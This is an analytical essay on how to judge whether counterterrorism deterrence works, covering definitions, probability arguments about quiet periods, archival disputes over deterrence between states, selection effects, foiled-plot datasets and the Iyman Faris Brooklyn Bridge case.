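# Measuring whether counterterrorism deterrence works, and the stretching of the word "deterrence"

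## What counts as deterring a terrorist attack?

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something they could and otherwise would do, by convincing them that the costs or the risk of failure outweigh the gain. Scholars of international relations have studied it since the 1940s, for most of that time as something states do to other states. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) dates the study of deterring terrorism only to the aftermath of the attacks on the United States of 11 September 2001. Terrorism here means a nonstate actor's use or threat of illegal violence to reach a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation. Sin takes this definition from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks.

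Governments try to deter terrorists with guards and barriers, long prison sentences, and air strikes on groups that have attacked them. When an expected attack does not happen, officials often credit these measures. They may be right, but the police may instead have broken up the plot, the group may have run out of money, or its leaders may have lost interest. An outside observer cannot tell which of these explanations is correct just from the fact that no attack happened.

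A claim of deterrence is therefore a claim that a group would have attacked without the threat or defence. For it to be true, the group must have had the means and the desire to attack, and must have held back because it expected the attack to fail or to bring it harm. That reason is hard to establish, since a group can know about the new guards at a station and stay at home for some other reason. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, re-examined two well-known studies of deterrence between states and found that researchers struggled to identify the successes and to infer what the would-be attackers had intended, even though governments keep archives. They treated the question of what would have happened without a vigorous deterrent effort as beyond the scope of their article.

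### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment works by making an actor fear what the defender will do afterwards, while deterrence by denial works by making the actor expect the attempt to fail. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction for states, and *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) applied it to terrorist groups. A threat to bomb a group's camps is deterrence by punishment. Scanners and concrete barriers at a likely target count as deterrence by denial only if the group knows about them and changes its mind because of them.

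*When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009) describes both denial and punishment in terms of expected values. The actor multiplies the net benefit of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adds up the results. It does the same for holding back, then picks the option with the higher total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful bombing is worth 100 to a group, a failed one −20 (for lost people and money), and holding back 10. If the group gives itself an even chance of success, attacking is worth 50 − 10 = 40, so it attacks. If the government posts guards and the group cuts its estimate of success to one in five, attacking is worth 20 − 16 = 4, which is less than 10, so denial has worked. If the government instead threatens a reprisal worth −80 to the group after any attempt, and the group sees an even chance that the government will carry it out, the value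 of attacking falls from 40 to 0, so punishment has worked.

The same arithmetic shows two ways deterrence can fail. A group that values success at 1,000 will attack despite both the guards and the threat, because the attempt is still worth 144. And if the group believes the reprisal will come whether or not it attacks, the 40 is subtracted from both options: attacking is worth 0 and holding back −30, so bombing is again the better choice. This is why Trager and Zagorcheva treat deterrence as a kind of bargain. The defender has to threaten the group but also offer, openly or by implication, something better if it refrains, and the group has to believe both. Davis and Jenkins (2002) described the difficulty in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. The United States was trying to eradicate terrorist organisations, the organisations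 knew it, and it was not clear what the two sides could still trade.

Trager and Zagorcheva add the condition that, at least in some circumstances, the deterrer itself must impose the costs. Under this condition, a preacher who convinces a recruit that bombing is a sin has prevented an attack through persuasion rather than deterrence. Other scholars define deterrence more broadly. Wilner (2011), in *Deterring the Undeterrable*, includes work on the religious and political reasons for violence.

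### Some neighbouring terms

General deterrence, as Lebow and Stein define it, relies on the existing balance of power between adversaries to keep one of them from seriously considering a challenge. Immediate deterrence aims to prevent a specific challenge to a well-defined and public commitment. A country whose police are widely feared may practise general deterrence every day, then turn to immediate deterrence when it learns of a threat to a summit and fills the streets with soldiers. Criminologists instead use "general deterrence" to mean the effect of one person's punishment on others who see it or hear of it, and "specific deterrence" to mean the effect of punishment on the person who expects or undergoes it (Tyler 2024). Research on terrorism borrows from both fields, so it helps to check which sense an author is using.

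Compellence is the use of threats to make someone do something, or stop doing it. In the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction, a deterrent threat is carried out if the adversary acts, and a compellent threat is carried out unless the adversary acts. The two are easy to confuse. Lebow and Stein thought several cases that others had classed as deterrence were compellence, such as when Austria-Hungary made Serbia end its occupation of northern Albania in 1913. The distinction is small for a terrorist group in the middle of a campaign, because "stop bombing us" and "do not bomb us again" are nearly the same demand.

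Defence reduces the harm from an attack, whatever the attacker believes. A barrier serves as defence if it stops a truck bomb, and as deterrence by denial if the driver's commander hears about it and decides not to send the truck. Researchers therefore can't tell by counting barriers whether a government has gained defence or deterrence.

### The claim that terrorists are beyond deterrence

After al Qaeda's attacks in September 2001, many officials and scholars held that deterrence did not apply to terrorists. President George W. Bush, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy* (2002), told the cadets that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". Trager and Zagorcheva found three arguments behind this view: that terrorists are irrational, that they are too committed to fear even death, and that they cannot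 be located for retaliation. They answered that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose strategies to serve them, that a state can threaten a group's political aims even when it cannot find the members, and that a network's supporters tend to be less committed than its fighters. Davis and Jenkins had earlier taken a middle position. They called deterrence "too limiting and too naive" a concept for the war on terrorism, but thought that threats might influence some parts of the system around al Qaeda, such as its wealthy financiers. They also thought that even hardened terrorists disliked operational risk. Knopf (2010), in *Terrorism and the Fourth Wave in Deterrence Research*, reported a surprising consensus that deterrence was still potentially relevant, though nobody expected it to work every time.

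### Why the bomb did not go off

Suppose a group of six people plans to bomb a capital city's central railway station in the first week of June. In April the government puts armed guards and bag scanners at the entrances, and announces that it will strike the group's camps abroad if anyone attacks the station. No bomb goes off in June. In July the interior minister says in a speech that deterrence worked.

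For the minister to be right, the group must have had someone willing to carry a bomb by the end of May, and either a working bomb or a way to get one. Its leaders must still have wanted to attack the station. They must have considered the scanners, or the camps, and decided that an attack was no longer worth attempting. It must also be true that the bomb would have gone off if the government had done nothing in April.

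Disruption means intervening to stop a particular plot, whether or not the actor still wants to attack. In this version of the example, the police followed a tip and seized the group's van on 28 May. The leaders had considered the guards and the threat and decided to go ahead anyway, and they would try again tomorrow with another van. The minister can fairly praise the police. If the guards had caught the bomber at the door, that would also be disruption, but strictly it would be a failure of deterrence too, because the group attempted the attack.

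The cause may have been incapacity, meaning that the group lacked the people, skill, money or equipment to attack. Its chemist, for example, might never have produced an explosive that worked. The leaders may have been as determined as ever, and even frightened of the air strikes, but removing the threat would have changed nothing. Lebow and Stein give an example from relations between states. President Sukarno of Indonesia threatened to take West Irian, the western half of New Guinea, by force, while the chief of his general staff warned that no invasion could take place before the middle of 1962. The two sides settled the dispute before the army thought itself ready. Because the army was not yet able to invade, the absence of an invasion does not by itself show that deterrence worked.

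Under changed intent, the group had a bomb ready and a way past the scanners but no longer wanted to attack, for reasons unrelated to any threat or defence. The government might have offered its political wing seats in a regional assembly, or a new leader might have decided that killing commuters would disgrace the cause. A similar explanation is that the group never meant to attack and the plan was only talk. Schaub points out that trying to deter someone who was not inclined to act is wasted effort at best and may provoke them. His example is Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter an American attempt at regime change that Khrushchev believed was coming.

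Displacement means moving the act to another target, method, place or time instead of giving it up. In August a bomb explodes in a market in the country's second city. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to securing a car, which makes thieves more likely to turn to an easier one. Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, call the effect risk transfer and warn that the danger may move to a target that the defender values highly. The minister is half right, because the scanners deterred the group from attacking the station, for the reason the definition requires, but did not deter it from terrorism. Sin separates these as deterring terrorism "as a tactic" and "as a strategy". A claim of deterrence has no clear meaning until it names the act, so "we deterred them" cannot be checked on its own.

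The absence of an attack may be due to chance, an explanation that is easy to overlook. A group may have the means and the wish to attack, be undeterred by guards, and face no intervention, yet not attack because a courier missed a train or two members fell out over money that week. Chance also affects timing. Groups that are able and willing to attack do not do so every month, so some periods without attacks are normal even when nothing holds them back. How much a longer gap proves is a question of probability.

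### Borderline cases

Real cases seldom fit just one explanation. Suppose that in March the police arrest the only member of a group who can build a bomb, a court sends her to prison for thirty years, and the other five drop the plan. Imprisoning her is incapacitation, but it may also have frightened the rest. One can try to separate the two effects by imagining that another bomb-maker offers to join. If the five would then resume the plan, they had stopped only because they lacked the skill, but if they would turn the newcomer away for fear of a similar sentence, that fear was enough by itself to stop them.

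But the five may have been both unable to build the bomb and too afraid to use it. If either cause were removed, the other would still prevent the attack. On the definition used here, this is not yet deterrence, because the group could not act. That doesn't mean the sentence has no deterrent effect, since the fear would begin to matter as soon as the group recovered the skill. The case is harder to classify if the five could find a replacement after a year of searching but decide that it is not worth the trouble. The state has then made an attack harder, and the group has held back for that reason. This seems to count as deterrence, but only if the search was a real option and the group actually considered it.

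Sin observes that killing a bomb-maker may only move an organisation from bombings to small-arms attacks, while killing a leader who insists on violence may lead the remaining members to debate giving it up. The weapon and the immediate result are the same in both cases. An outsider also cannot easily tell whether a government meant a strike to weaken a group or to warn it. Sin insists that deterrence does not aim to eliminate terrorists, although a campaign to deter them may involve doing so.

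Sometimes the answer depends on whose decision one looks at. Suppose a rich sympathiser is paying for the station plot, and the government threatens to seize the property of anyone who funds the group. The sympathiser stops paying, and the six run out of money in May. This is clearly incapacity for the six, but deterrence by punishment for the sympathiser, who could have kept paying and wanted to. Both Davis and Jenkins and Trager and Zagorcheva put much of their hope in deterring people like the sympathiser, so this mixture of deterrence and incapacity is probably common wherever deterrence works at all.

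Deterrence by denial can be hard to distinguish from incapacity. Suppose the station's defences become so good that no bomb the group could build would get inside. If the group could still make an attempt but stays away because it expects to fail, denial has deterred it. Calling this incapacity would mean that denial stopped counting as deterrence exactly where it was most effective.

General deterrence leaves the least evidence. Six people with a grievance may never discuss a bombing because each assumes the police would catch them, or because the idea repels them. In either case they make no plan and buy no chemicals, so the police have no reason to open a file on them.

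## How much does a run of quiet years prove?

The interior minister in the railway example could point to only one quiet June, but real officials often have much longer runs. In The Cipher Brief's *Fifteen Years After 9/11* (2016), Will Hurd, then a member of the US House of Representatives, credited the security agencies for the absence of another foreign-planned attack inside the United States since 2001. Fifteen quiet years are better evidence than one quiet month in one respect, because luck is less likely to explain them. But the gap could still be due to deterrence, disruption, incapacity or changed intent, and its length does little to show which.

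### Luck

Suppose attacks follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per year. The probability of no attack in t years is then e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from multiplying together the chances of no attack on each day. At one attack every two years, the chance of no attack on a given day is about 0.99863, so the chance of none in four years (1,461 days) is about 0.99863^1461, or 0.135.

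If attacks come once every two years on average, four quiet years happen by chance 13.5% of the time, and six quiet years 5% of the time. Many researchers use 5% as the threshold below which they stop attributing a result to chance. If attacks come once a decade on average, four quiet years have a probability of 67%, and it takes 30 quiet years for the probability to fall to 5%. As a rule of thumb, a quiet period has to last about three times the average gap between attacks to reach that threshold.

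Nobody knows the true attack rate, r. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely to be one attack every two years or one every ten. Four quiet years have a probability of 0.67 at the lower rate and 0.135 at the higher, so after four quiet years the odds favour the lower rate by about five to one. Attacks are probably rarer than she feared, but they may have been that rare before the government did anything.

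Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11* (Mueller and Stewart, 2012) reports that 79% of experts polled in 2006 thought an attack on the scale of 11 September was certain or likely in the country by the end of 2011. Compared with that forecast, the quiet looked like an achievement. But the political scientist John Mueller had already pointed out, in *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* (2006), that the country had also suffered no international terrorist attack in the five years before September 2001, when it was doing much less to protect itself. At a rate of one attack in about ten years, which is a crude estimate, the probability of five quiet years is 61%.

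Attacks also tend to come in bursts, which makes long gaps more common than the simple formula implies. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (Ross and Markwick, 2026) models the deadliest 5% of days for terrorism worldwide between 1968 and 2009. In the model, each extreme day temporarily raises the chance of another. If attacks still average one every two years but arrive three at a time, within a few weeks of each other, bursts begin only once every six years on average, and the probability of four quiet years rises from 13.5% to about 51%.

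Researchers who study war have the same problem with longer periods. The historian Henry Buckle wrote in 1858 that war was plainly declining, citing nearly forty years of peace before the latest hostilities. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the passage as a warning. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, and found that a period as peaceful as 1940 to 2003 had a 62% chance of occurring. The post-war pattern would have to continue for roughly another century before it could be distinguished from chance.

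### Very large attacks

A run of years without an attack proves less when such attacks are rare, and the attacks that governments most want to prevent are extremely rare. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated how likely an attack as deadly as the one on New York in 2001 had been. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by their count. The deadliest remaining attack killed about 500. They then fitted curves to the remaining attacks that killed ten or more people and extended the curves to 2,749 deaths.

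One of these curves was a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll cuts the frequency of attacks by the same factor. With the estimated exponent, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about one twenty-fifth as common as those that kill at least ten. Under one version of this curve, any single deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of reaching the New York toll, but there were so many attacks that the chance of at least one doing so over the forty years was 30%. Across all the curves, estimates of this chance ranged from 11% to 35%.

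If these figures are treated as a constant rate, the world would need to go between 280 and 1,000 years without such an attack before the chance of so long a gap fell to 5%, and no government will ever have a record that long. In the same paper's forecasts, the chance of at least one attack of this size between 2012 and 2021 was 19% to 46% if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, and 4% to 12% if they fell to 400 a year. A decade without one was therefore the more likely outcome in both cases. The forecasts cover the whole world, so the chance of such an attack in any one country was lower still.

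Statisticians who discussed the paper pointed out that its estimates are uncertain. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, noted that the forecasts ran from 0.04 to 0.94 once the most pessimistic scenario was included, mainly because nobody knew how many attacks would occur that decade. When he refitted the data on bombings with a separate curve for the 43 deadliest, the estimated chance that a bombing would have matched the 2001 attack fell from 37% to about 4%. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended simple curves as less likely to overfit, but accepted that statistics offers no clear way to choose between models that disagree about the largest events.

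White (2013) used the assassinations of American presidents to show how badly a short record of rare events can mislead. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster that year would have expected no assassinations in the next forty years, but three presidents were killed by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on those forty years would have expected five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

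A more important limit for deterrence is that Clauset and Woodard's figures include only attacks that happened, and so leave out any that governments prevented between 1968 and 2007. The estimated rate is therefore the rate with guards, prisons and police at work. Comparing a later quiet period with that rate could at best show that prevention had improved, not how many attacks there would have been without prevention.

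### When luck is ruled out

Suppose attacks really did come every two years, four years have passed without one, and an analyst wants to know why. Before looking at the record, she gives deterrence a 20% chance of being the main reason, disruption 30%, incapacity 20%, changed intent 20% and chance 10%. These numbers are invented, and the explanations are mutually exclusive here, although they often combine in real cases.

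She uses Bayes's rule to revise these probabilities. She multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of four quiet years if that explanation were true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. She thinks four quiet years have a probability of 0.9 under each of the first four explanations, since an attack might still slip through. Under chance the probability is 0.135, from the formula above. The product for deterrence is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the total over all five explanations is 0.8235, so the revised probability of deterrence is 0.18 divided by 0.8235, or about 22%.

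| Explanation | Starting belief | Probability of four quiet years | Belief after the quiet years | Probability of few foiled plots | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 20% | 0.9 | 22% | 0.8 | 31% |
| Disruption | 30% | 0.9 | 33% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Incapacity | 20% | 0.9 | 22% | 0.8 | 31% |
| Changed intent | 20% | 0.9 | 22% | 0.8 | 31% |
| Chance | 10% | 0.135 | 2% | 0.1 | under 1% |

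Her belief that something other than chance explains the quiet has risen from 90% to 98%, while her belief in deterrence has risen only from 20% to 22%. An official who says "this can't be luck, so deterrence works" mistakes the first result for the second. Even if the quiet lasted forty years and chance were ruled out, her belief in deterrence would rise no higher than 22.2%, as long as the other three explanations kept predicting quiet as well as deterrence does.

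The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on her starting estimates, and two people who watch the same four years can disagree as much afterwards as they did before. A minister who started with 60% for deterrence and 10% for each of the other explanations would end at 66% for deterrence. A sceptic who started with 5% for deterrence, and also 10% for chance, would end at about 5.5%.

Disruption arguably predicts quiet less well than the other explanations do. If groups launch two plots a year and the police stop each one with a probability of 90%, the chance that they stop all eight in four years is only 43%. Mueller made this argument about the United States, reasoning that one or two people with a gun can terrorise a city, so protective measures would have to be nearly perfect to account for the absence of attacks. Using 0.43 instead of 0.9 as the probability of quiet under disruption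 raises the probability of deterrence to 26%, but it does the same for incapacity and changed intent. Mueller concluded that the United States contained almost no terrorists to stop.

The analyst next learns that the police foiled few plots in those four years. If groups had kept plotting at the old rate, she would expect more foiled plots, whether police or luck was preventing attacks, so she gives the finding a probability of 0.1 under either disruption or chance. Groups that were deterred, unable or no longer interested would have started few plots, so she gives it 0.8 under deterrence, incapacity or changed intent. The probability of disruption falls to 6%, while that of deterrence rises to 31%, the same as for incapacity and changed intent.

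Mueller cited evidence of this kind from a secret 2005 FBI report, which acknowledged that after more than three years of searching the bureau had not identified a single true al Qaeda sleeper cell in the country. That counts heavily against the idea that the police were stopping a stream of attacks by such cells. It is equally consistent with his view that there were hardly any terrorists and with the possibility that would-be attackers had decided the risk was too great. Counts of plots and arrests also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how hard the police look. Cato Unbound's *An Exaggerated Threat* (2012) noted that arrests can rise without any increase in plotting when investigators get wider powers, as the FBI did from late 2008.

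Evidence helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Another quiet year is about as probable under deterrence as under incapacity, so it doesn't help us choose between them, however accurately it is recorded. Evidence that the group had a working bomb and people willing to carry it would count against incapacity, and evidence that its leaders still wanted to attack would count against changed intent. Evidence of the decision itself would be the most useful. Suppose the police capture a memo in which the leaders call off an attack because of the guards, and the analyst puts the probability of such a find at 0.3 under deterrence and 0.03 under everything else. The probability of deterrence then rises from 31% to 82%, a far larger change than four quiet years produced, provided that the memo is genuine and the leaders meant what they wrote.

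### Attack counts as a measure of success

Governments nevertheless tend to judge their policies by the number of attacks, partly for administrative reasons. US law requires most federal agencies to set goals and measure their progress, and attacks are easy to count. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Terrorism* (2007), which describes this requirement, found that Western policymakers often define success as the absence of attacks, and gave several reasons to distrust this measure. A group that has gone quiet may be in a "waiting period", or may have turned to politics. It may also be moving its resources from small attacks to a much more destructive one, in which case the number of attacks falls while the danger grows.

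A quiet period may mean that a group is preparing a worse attack, which is a real weakness in the measure. But if quiet can always be explained this way, no number of quiet years could ever show that a threat had passed. Mueller tested the explanation against the time that plots take. The 2001 attacks took about two years to prepare and the Madrid train bombings of 2004 less than six months, so a group still biding its time in 2006 would have been waiting a long while by comparison.

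When attacks fall after a new policy, the policy may not be the cause. Van Um and Pisoiu (2015), in *Dealing with uncertainty*, a review of research on whether counterterrorism works, call this the "attribution problem". Governments usually do several things at once. Israel, for instance, used roadblocks, raids and a separation wall during the same years, so comparing the number of attacks before and after cannot show which of them caused a drop. Rivalry inside a group can also reduce attacks without any government action. The review found that most studies nonetheless relied on a single indicator of terrorist activity, such as the intensity of attacks.

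Van Um and Pisoiu suggest separating three things that people call effectiveness: output, outcome and impact. For a law to freeze terrorist funds, the output is the passing of the law, the outcome is that the authorities freeze the money and the group runs short, and the impact is that the group carries out fewer attacks as a result. An agency can truthfully report success on the first two and know nothing about the third. The distinction makes claims easier to compare, but it doesn't solve the attribution problem, because nobody can observe whether the shortage of money caused the drop in attacks.

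A rising count can also mislead. The worldwide total of terrorist attacks rose after 2001, and critics could take this as proof that the American campaign had failed. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point attributed some of the increase to better reporting and some to wars in which insurgents used terrorist tactics. This is a reasonable defence, but anyone who accepts it has to be equally cautious about crediting the campaign when the total falls.

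### Deciding without proof

Officials can reasonably answer much of this by saying that they cannot wait for proof. They must decide this year whether to pay for the guards, and it would take thirty quiet years for the probability of such a run by luck alone to drop below 5%. Removing the guards as a test might get people killed. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism*, which otherwise criticizes American overreaction, accepts that without credible responses the risk of another catastrophe could become unacceptable.

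This argument is right as a defence of acting under uncertainty. Suppose the guards cost 20 million dollars a year, an attack would do 500 million dollars of damage, and there is a one in five chance that the guards are deterring the group. If they are, and removing them would lead to one attack every two years, the expected loss from removing them is 0.2 × 0.5 × 500 million, or 50 million dollars a year. Keeping them is sensible even though deterrence is probably not the reason for the quiet. If removing them would lead to only one attack a decade, the expected loss is 10 million dollars a year and the guards cost more than they save. (Both sums leave out the guards' value as defence.) Neither decision requires proof that the guards deter attacks, but both require an honest estimate of the probability that they do and of the attack rate without them. A minister who has announced that deterrence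 worked is treating a one in five chance as nearly certain.

The reply is weaker when officials have to choose between policies. If disruption explains the quiet, extra money should go to detectives. If the group has lost interest, it may be better not to spend the money on counterterrorism at all. The same quiet years can be cited equally well in support of guards, air strikes and peace talks, so "we cannot take the risk of stopping" can be used to defend every programme that was running at the time. The argument also assumes that continuing is safe, which is plausible for bag scanners but much less so for reprisals, since they can provoke the attacks they are meant to prevent.

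Officials should say beforehand what they expect, even when they need to act quickly. Perl (2006), in *Measuring Progress, or Lack Thereof, in Combating Terrorism*, quoted an old saying about throwing darts and calling wherever they land the target, and observed that governments tend to want to justify the strategy they are already pursuing. The Congressional Research Service also warned against rewriting goals afterwards to match the results. A minister could state in April how many attacks to expect without the guards, and which attacks elsewhere would count as displacement. This would take almost no effort and cause no delay, and the results in July could then show whether the minister was wrong.

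## Can records of intentions show that someone was deterred?

A captured memo in which leaders call off an attack because of the guards would support the minister's claim better than years without an attack. Outsiders seldom find such memos from terrorist groups, but governments keep minutes, telegrams and war plans, and historians eventually read many of them. If written records were enough to settle whether deterrence had worked, the question should be settled by now for crises between states. But two pairs of political scientists studied many of the same crises, using the same definition of deterrence, and reached nearly opposite results.

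### Thirty-four successes, or two

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett listed 58 crises in which a state threatened another country and an outside power threatened to fight in that country's defence. Scholars call this extended deterrence, because the power making the threat is protecting someone else. Huth and Russett judged that the outside power's threat had worked in 34 of the crises, or 59%. Lebow and Stein assessed 51 of the 58, accepted only ten as cases of deterrence, and counted at most two of those as successes. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) reviewed the dispute and found that the two sides differed mainly over what evidence of a state's intentions they required.

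Huth and Russett required at least one political or military leader to be recommending or considering force, and this had to show in something the state did or said, such as moving troops. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many purposes, so only other historical evidence could establish an intention to attack. They gave most weight to documents and to their own reading of the context. They concluded that Germany "never seriously considered attacking France" over Morocco in 1911 and that Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff, and they removed such cases from the list.

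Their disagreement over Turkey in 1946 shows how much their standards differed. Huth and Russett relied mainly on British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements that March. Lebow and Stein cited historians who regarded Soviet pressure on Turkey as purely diplomatic and had evidence that the Turks did too. In their reply, *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), Huth and Russett called Turkish and American opinions of Soviet intentions irrelevant because, they argued, the question was whether the Soviet Union had threatened to use force. But a claim that the Soviet Union was deterred depends on whether it intended to use force.

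Lebow and Stein were right on this point, and Huth and Russett largely conceded it. They had themselves dropped some cases when new evidence suggested that the supposed attacker never intended to attack. But they pointed out that no documents were available for a number of the crises, and they cited scholars who distrust leaders' own texts as partly self-justifying. Their most damaging complaint was that Lebow and Stein had set out no rules for judging intentions that applied to every case and didn't depend on the known outcome.

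A historian who knows that no attack came can easily mistake hesitation in the files for lack of interest. Because every deterrence success ends without an attack, this mistake leads historians to leave out successes more often than failures.

Even a full archive may not settle whether deterrence worked. Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the prospect of war with Britain and France helped dissuade him. Britain and France also gave him the Sudetenland, the Czechoslovak border region he was demanding. Fearon observes that the threat succeeded if the act to be deterred was an invasion, but failed if it was taking territory by threatening force. Lebow and Stein first classed the crisis as a partial success and later as a failure, without changing their account of what had happened.

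### Why credible threats can fail more often

Fearon thought that better documents would not have ended the dispute, because both sides had overlooked how a crisis begins. His explanation is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the choices that bring a case into the record also affect its outcome.

A leader who threatens another country and then backs down usually suffers politically at home, so a leader who would back down if the other side resisted has a reason not to make the threat at all. This reason becomes stronger the more the leader expects resistance, so opportunists hoping for an easy gain stay away from defenders who look ready to fight. The states that challenge such a defender anyway tend to be determined. The defender can see this and has little reason to bluff, so its threat in response is highly credible. But the challenger expected that threat before making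 its challenge and had already decided to accept the risk.

By the same reasoning, the opposite happens when a defender looks weak. Opportunists challenge it, and it may respond by bluffing. Its threats are less credible but often work, because opportunists will not accept much risk of war.

Suppose that 80 opportunists and 20 determined states each have a quarrel with some defender. Opportunists always give up when the defender answers with a threat, and determined states never do.

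| | Defenders expected to give way | Defenders expected to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists that challenge | 80 | 4 |
| Determined states that challenge | 20 | 15 |
| Challenges that the defender's threat stops | 80 of 100 (80%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Attacks | 20 | 15 |

The defenders who look ready to fight suffer fewer attacks, but a researcher who studied only the crises would find that their threats failed four times out of five. Most of their successes were among the 81 challenges that never took place. In any one crisis, a more credible threat should still work better, and Fearon does not argue otherwise.

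This helps explain the two counts. Lebow and Stein kept the crises in which both sides' threats were credible signs of what they meant to do, and by Fearon's argument, deterrence should fail most often in those crises. Their demand for evidence of serious planning has a similar effect. By the time a government draws up war plans, it has usually concluded that bargaining will not get it what it wants, and it is hard to stop. A government deterred before it makes such plans may leave no record that it would have attacked.

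Fearon tested the argument on several crises. In 1914 Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to reject its ultimatum and fight. Serbia mobilised, a credible sign that it would resist, and Austria-Hungary attacked anyway. In the Venezuelan debt dispute of 1903, Germany had expected no resistance from the United States. When the Americans massed warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although historians still argue over whether Theodore Roosevelt had made a proper threat.

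The statistical evidence is also fairly favourable to Fearon's argument. Using Huth's data, he found that defenders were more likely to fight for allies and nearby countries, and that threats on their behalf were more likely to fail. Arms transfers also fitted the argument, since they were associated with defenders not fighting and with threats succeeding. Trade did not fit, because defenders with strong trade ties were more likely to fight and their threats were more likely to succeed. Fearon called his case evidence supportive rather than decisive.

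### Terrorists who keep plotting

Terrorists do not usually announce a challenge and wait for the government to answer, so the political damage from backing down matters less to them. But anyone who recruits a friend or looks for a weapon risks a long prison sentence, and the risk grows with the number of police investigating. Heavy policing should therefore discourage half-hearted plotters first and leave a smaller group who are harder to frighten.

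If the threat of prison keeps some people from committing crimes, defendants are a poor sample for judging whether it deters. Twenty defendants in a row may say that they never cared about the sentence, but people who did care may never have offended, so no court will hear from them. For the same reason, a new threat aimed at a cell that is already plotting under heavy surveillance will probably fail, and we can learn little from that failure about how the surveillance affects everyone else.

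Applying the argument to terrorism calls for caution, for two reasons. First, some people keep plotting because they underestimate the danger, so their persistence may reflect ignorance as much as resolve. Second, a minister could use the argument as an excuse, attributing every attack to a few exceptionally determined people and claiming that the policy scared off many others who were never detected. The selection effect makes attacks weaker evidence against deterrence, but it does not make them evidence that deterrence works. To support the minister's claim, researchers would need to know how many people began to plan an attack and how many gave up.

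### Counting the plots that failed

Records of foiled plots supply part of this information. Researchers who study terrorism usually count completed attacks, then test which conditions predict a higher count. In *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025) asked whether leaving out foiled plots distorts the results. They examined how closely plots and attacks correlate, and analysed jihadist violence in Europe using each measure. They found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether researchers use plots or attacks. Adjusting for the capability of a state's security services did not remove the problem.

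The reason is what they call plot attrition, the tendency of plots to collapse because the police intervene or something else goes wrong. If every country lost the same share of its plots, attacks would still be a fair guide to the differences between countries. In a talk published as the University of Oslo's *foiled plots the untapped data resource*, Petter Nesser, who has spent years cataloguing jihadist plots at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, showed that the share varies widely. He put the share foiled at 74% in Britain and 41% in France. If each country had 100 plots, Britain would suffer 26 attacks and France 59. A researcher who counted only attacks might blame France's approach to integrating Muslim immigrants for a difference that was due to the police.

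Attrition can also look like displacement. Nesser cited a study of European jihadists in which people acting alone escaped detection in 57% of cases and groups in only 26%. If individuals and groups began equal numbers of plots, individuals would carry out more than two-thirds of the attacks. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) reports that networks kept planning big attacks and the authorities kept foiling them. Someone who counted only attacks would miss 58.2% of the activity in the dataset and could easily conclude that security measures had pushed terrorists from large operations to small ones.

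Plot data help to distinguish deterrence from disruption, but not from incapacity or changed intent. Suppose a country goes from 20 attacks and 20 foiled plots a year to 10 attacks and 30 foiled plots. Attacks have halved because the police foiled more plots, while people are plotting as much as before. Europe in 2018 looked similar. Jihadist attacks fell to about half the level of the previous two years, but by Nesser's count there were still more attacks and foiled plots combined than in any year before 2015.

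These counts have their own weaknesses. Governments sometimes have an interest in exaggerating a plot, and Nesser warns that a case can look quite different at trial than in the first news reports. He grades the evidence for the perpetrator, the target and the preparations, and excludes a plot if all three are doubtful. He also requires some material step towards an attack. This is a sensible rule for a catalogue of plots, but it leaves out anyone who thinks about an attack, sees the guards and drops the idea before taking such a step.

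A few of the foiled plots Nesser records failed because the plotter changed their mind. These cases should be the most informative about deterrence, since someone began to prepare and then stopped.

### Iyman Faris and the Brooklyn Bridge

Iyman Faris, a truck driver in Columbus, Ohio, was born in Kashmir and became an American citizen in 1999. In late 2000 he visited an al Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan and met Osama bin Laden. In 2002 a senior al Qaeda figure discussed with him a plan to destroy a bridge in New York City. Faris went to look at the Brooklyn Bridge, decided the plan would not work, and sent word through an intermediary that "the weather is too hot". The FBI questioned him in March 2003. He pleaded guilty to supporting al Qaeda that May, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in October.

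This appears to be the evidence that the minister in the railway example lacked. A man with orders from al Qaeda inspected a bridge and told his superiors that he expected the plot to fail. According to the Department of Justice's *Iyman Faris Sentenced for Providing Material Support to Al Qaeda* (2003), he thought so because of the bridge's "security and structure". This seems to be at least partly deterrence by denial.

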